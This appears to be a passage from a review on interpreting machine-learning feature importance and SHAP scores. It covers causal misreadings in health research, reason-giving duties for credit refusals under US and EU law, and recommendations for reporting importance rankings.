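Several reviews have looked at how researchers describe importance scores, but none counts how often they call a high-scoring feature a cause. The closest is *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), which covers 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME, another method for explaining single predictions. It classifies the interpretations in 42.5 percent of them, or about 77, as problematic because they treat explanations of a model as findings about the data. That figure includes both causal claims and claims about association. The review criticizes, for example, a recommendation of features with positive average SHAP values "because they have positive effects" on the outcome.

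*The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research* (Caterson, Lewin and Williamson, 2024) reviews 76 papers, 63 of which used SHAP. It reports that most of the papers emphasized interpretation methods for causal reasoning, but gives no count. *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction* (2026) warns that authors may describe important features as causes of disease without realizing it.

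This language also appears in observational health research more generally, and *Position* (2024) collects figures on how often. In one set of obesity and nutrition studies from 2006, 31 percent used inappropriate causal language in the title or abstract. Among the 50 health studies shared most on social media in 2015, 34 percent used language too strong for their evidence. Researchers who call their top-ranked feature a risk factor may be following a habit that predates SHAP.

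Readers often can't correct for this because papers don't report enough. *A systematic review of machine learning models for management, prediction and classification of ARDS* found that 13 of the 15 studies of acute respiratory distress syndrome that tried to explain their models used feature importance, and most didn't say how they calculated it. Caterson and colleagues found that SHAP and permutation importance often ranked features differently, and that authors rarely commented on the differences. Even their review describes the original random forest score as retraining the model on shuffled values and comparing impurity, which mixes up three measures.

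The problem affects a lot of research. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (2026) found importance rankings in 45 of 121 studies. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis* (2026) counted 64 studies that reported some form of explanation, most of which described the whole model. It notes that features such as the dose of drugs that raise blood pressure may reflect how ill a patient already is. A reader who interpreted a high importance score for the dose as a causal effect might conclude that the treatment causes deaths.

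### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to tell a refused applicant the main factors behind that particular decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons to be specific, so it isn't enough to say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary on the regulation adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

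A ranking for the whole model can't meet this requirement because it is the same for everyone. In the three-tree loan model, income ranks first, but a fifth of rejected applicants have a high income. The statement that income was the main reason for their rejection would be false.

Attribution scores for a single applicant are more suitable, as *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, by researchers at the lender Discover, points out. A lender could turn them into reasons as follows:

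1. Choose a comparison group and calculate the applicant's score for each feature relative to it.
2. Combine features that measure the same thing, such as two records of income.
3. Keep the features that pushed the decision toward refusal.
4. Take the largest few and describe each in specific terms.

The choice of comparison group can change the answer. The commentary allows a comparison with either all applicants or those who only just passed. Suppose a scorecard adds up points for three factors, and an applicant needs 75 points but gets 60.

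| Factor | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 35 | 25 |
| Income | 15 | 25 | 28 |
| Low debt | 25 | 20 | 24 |

This applicant's largest shortfall is 15 points on payment history when compared with all applicants, but 13 points on income when compared with those who just passed. For a scorecard like this, the shortfalls are interventional Shapley values with the sign reversed, and the comparison group is the background data. An analyst who picks a background dataset for SHAP is choosing whom to compare the applicant with, and here that choice changes the main reason for refusal given in the notice. Comparing the applicant with people who just passed seems closer to what a refused applicant wants to know.

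The version of the Shapley value matters too. The commentary requires the reasons to be factors the lender actually considered, but observational Shapley values can give credit to a feature the model never uses. Path-dependent TreeSHAP scores depend on the order of the splits, so two lenders that make identical decisions could send the same applicant different main reasons. Interventional values avoid both problems.

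The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which issues Regulation B, addressed complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that a lender can't excuse a missing explanation by saying its technology is too complicated to understand. In 2023 it added that lenders can't just tick the nearest reason on a sample form if that reason isn't specific and accurate. Circulars are only guidance, and the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check that a circular is still in effect before relying on it. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it applies even if the circulars are withdrawn.

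A lawful notice can still leave an applicant confused. The commentary doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, and an accurate list of reasons doesn't necessarily show what would reverse the decision.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

European data protection law comes closer to requiring an explanation of what would have changed the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment.

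The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her personal data into the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

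By this standard, a global ranking gives too little information, and a printout of every path through a large forest gives too much. A ranking shows which inputs matter across all customers, but not this customer's data or the effect of changing them. SHAP values for one person come closer to meeting the standard, but they don't show which input values would change the decision. The three-tree lender could give a better explanation to an applicant aged 25 with an income of 60 and a debt of 20 by saying, "We would have approved the loan if your debt had been under 10." The lender can verify this by running the model once.

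In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts who judged explanations against the GDPR were divided about SHAP. They described a SHAP plot for an individual decision as anything from "somewhat useful" to "uninformative", and two thought it could mislead. But some thought it could help customers contest a decision by showing them where to ask further questions. A customer may notice that the lender's record of their debt is wrong, for example, without fully understanding the score.

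The Court's suggestion is a counterfactual explanation, the type that skewed causal beliefs in Tešić and Hahn's experiments. Only about half of Xuan and colleagues' participants understood what such explanations showed. A refused applicant still needs to know what would change the model's decision, so these findings don't justify withholding the explanation. But the lender should make clear that it describes the model, and that paying off a debt won't necessarily make someone more reliable.

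Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision procedure and the main elements of the decision. A person can request these from the organization using the system. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

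A ranking satisfies neither part of the legal requirement. It can't show whether an employee reviewed the model's output or simply accepted it, and the model's most important features aren't necessarily the main elements of a particular decision. Attributions for an individual decision could help identify those elements, but the organization would have to describe its own procedure to explain how employees used the output.

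Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define and govern high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, so postponing those rules could delay it in practice. Anyone relying on the right should check the dates in the current text of the Act.

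### Reporting a ranking

According to *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (2026), TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting prediction models, requires transparent explanation. But a list of influential features conveys little. For example, the article names sedative use among the most influential predictors in a model of intensive care patients with *E. coli* infections. A reader can't tell from this whether sedation raised or lowered the predictions, or whether doctors simply gave more sedatives to sicker patients.

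Most importantly, authors should state what they intend a ranking to show. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* (2026), a study of fertility treatment, does this well. It warns that a high SHAP score for embryo quality doesn't show that changing embryo quality would change the chance of a live birth. It suggests using the top predictors to decide which data to collect for prediction, which requires no causal claim. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, part of SHAP's documentation, gives a similar warning. Authors who want to make a causal claim should state the assumptions behind it, since *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) warns that a causal reading of a predictive model is often not possible.

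Authors should also name the exact measure, including the software version and any settings that affect the scores. "Feature importance" alone could mean, for example, an impurity, permutation or Shapley score. An axis label such as "rise in squared error after shuffling" would help more than "score", which many of Kaur and colleagues' participants could only repeat. Readers tend to infer a direction that the ranking doesn't contain, so authors should put a partial dependence plot for each of the top few features next to it.

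The report should also describe the population the data came from, whether the scores were computed on training or test cases, and, for Shapley values, the background dataset. If features are strongly correlated, the report should list the groups and give each group a joint score. Otherwise, a reader might discard several features that look unimportant only because they overlap. The report should also show how much the scores vary with new test cases and how much the ranking changes when the model is retrained.

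All of this needn't take much space. With 2,000 test cases, a caption for the running example could read:

"Shuffling X1 among 2,000 test cases that the model did not train on raises the squared error by 2.0 (standard error 0.1), while shuffling X2 does not change it. X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9. The best model without X1 has an error only 0.19 higher, but without either feature the error rises by 1. These scores describe how this model uses its inputs and do not show what causes Y."
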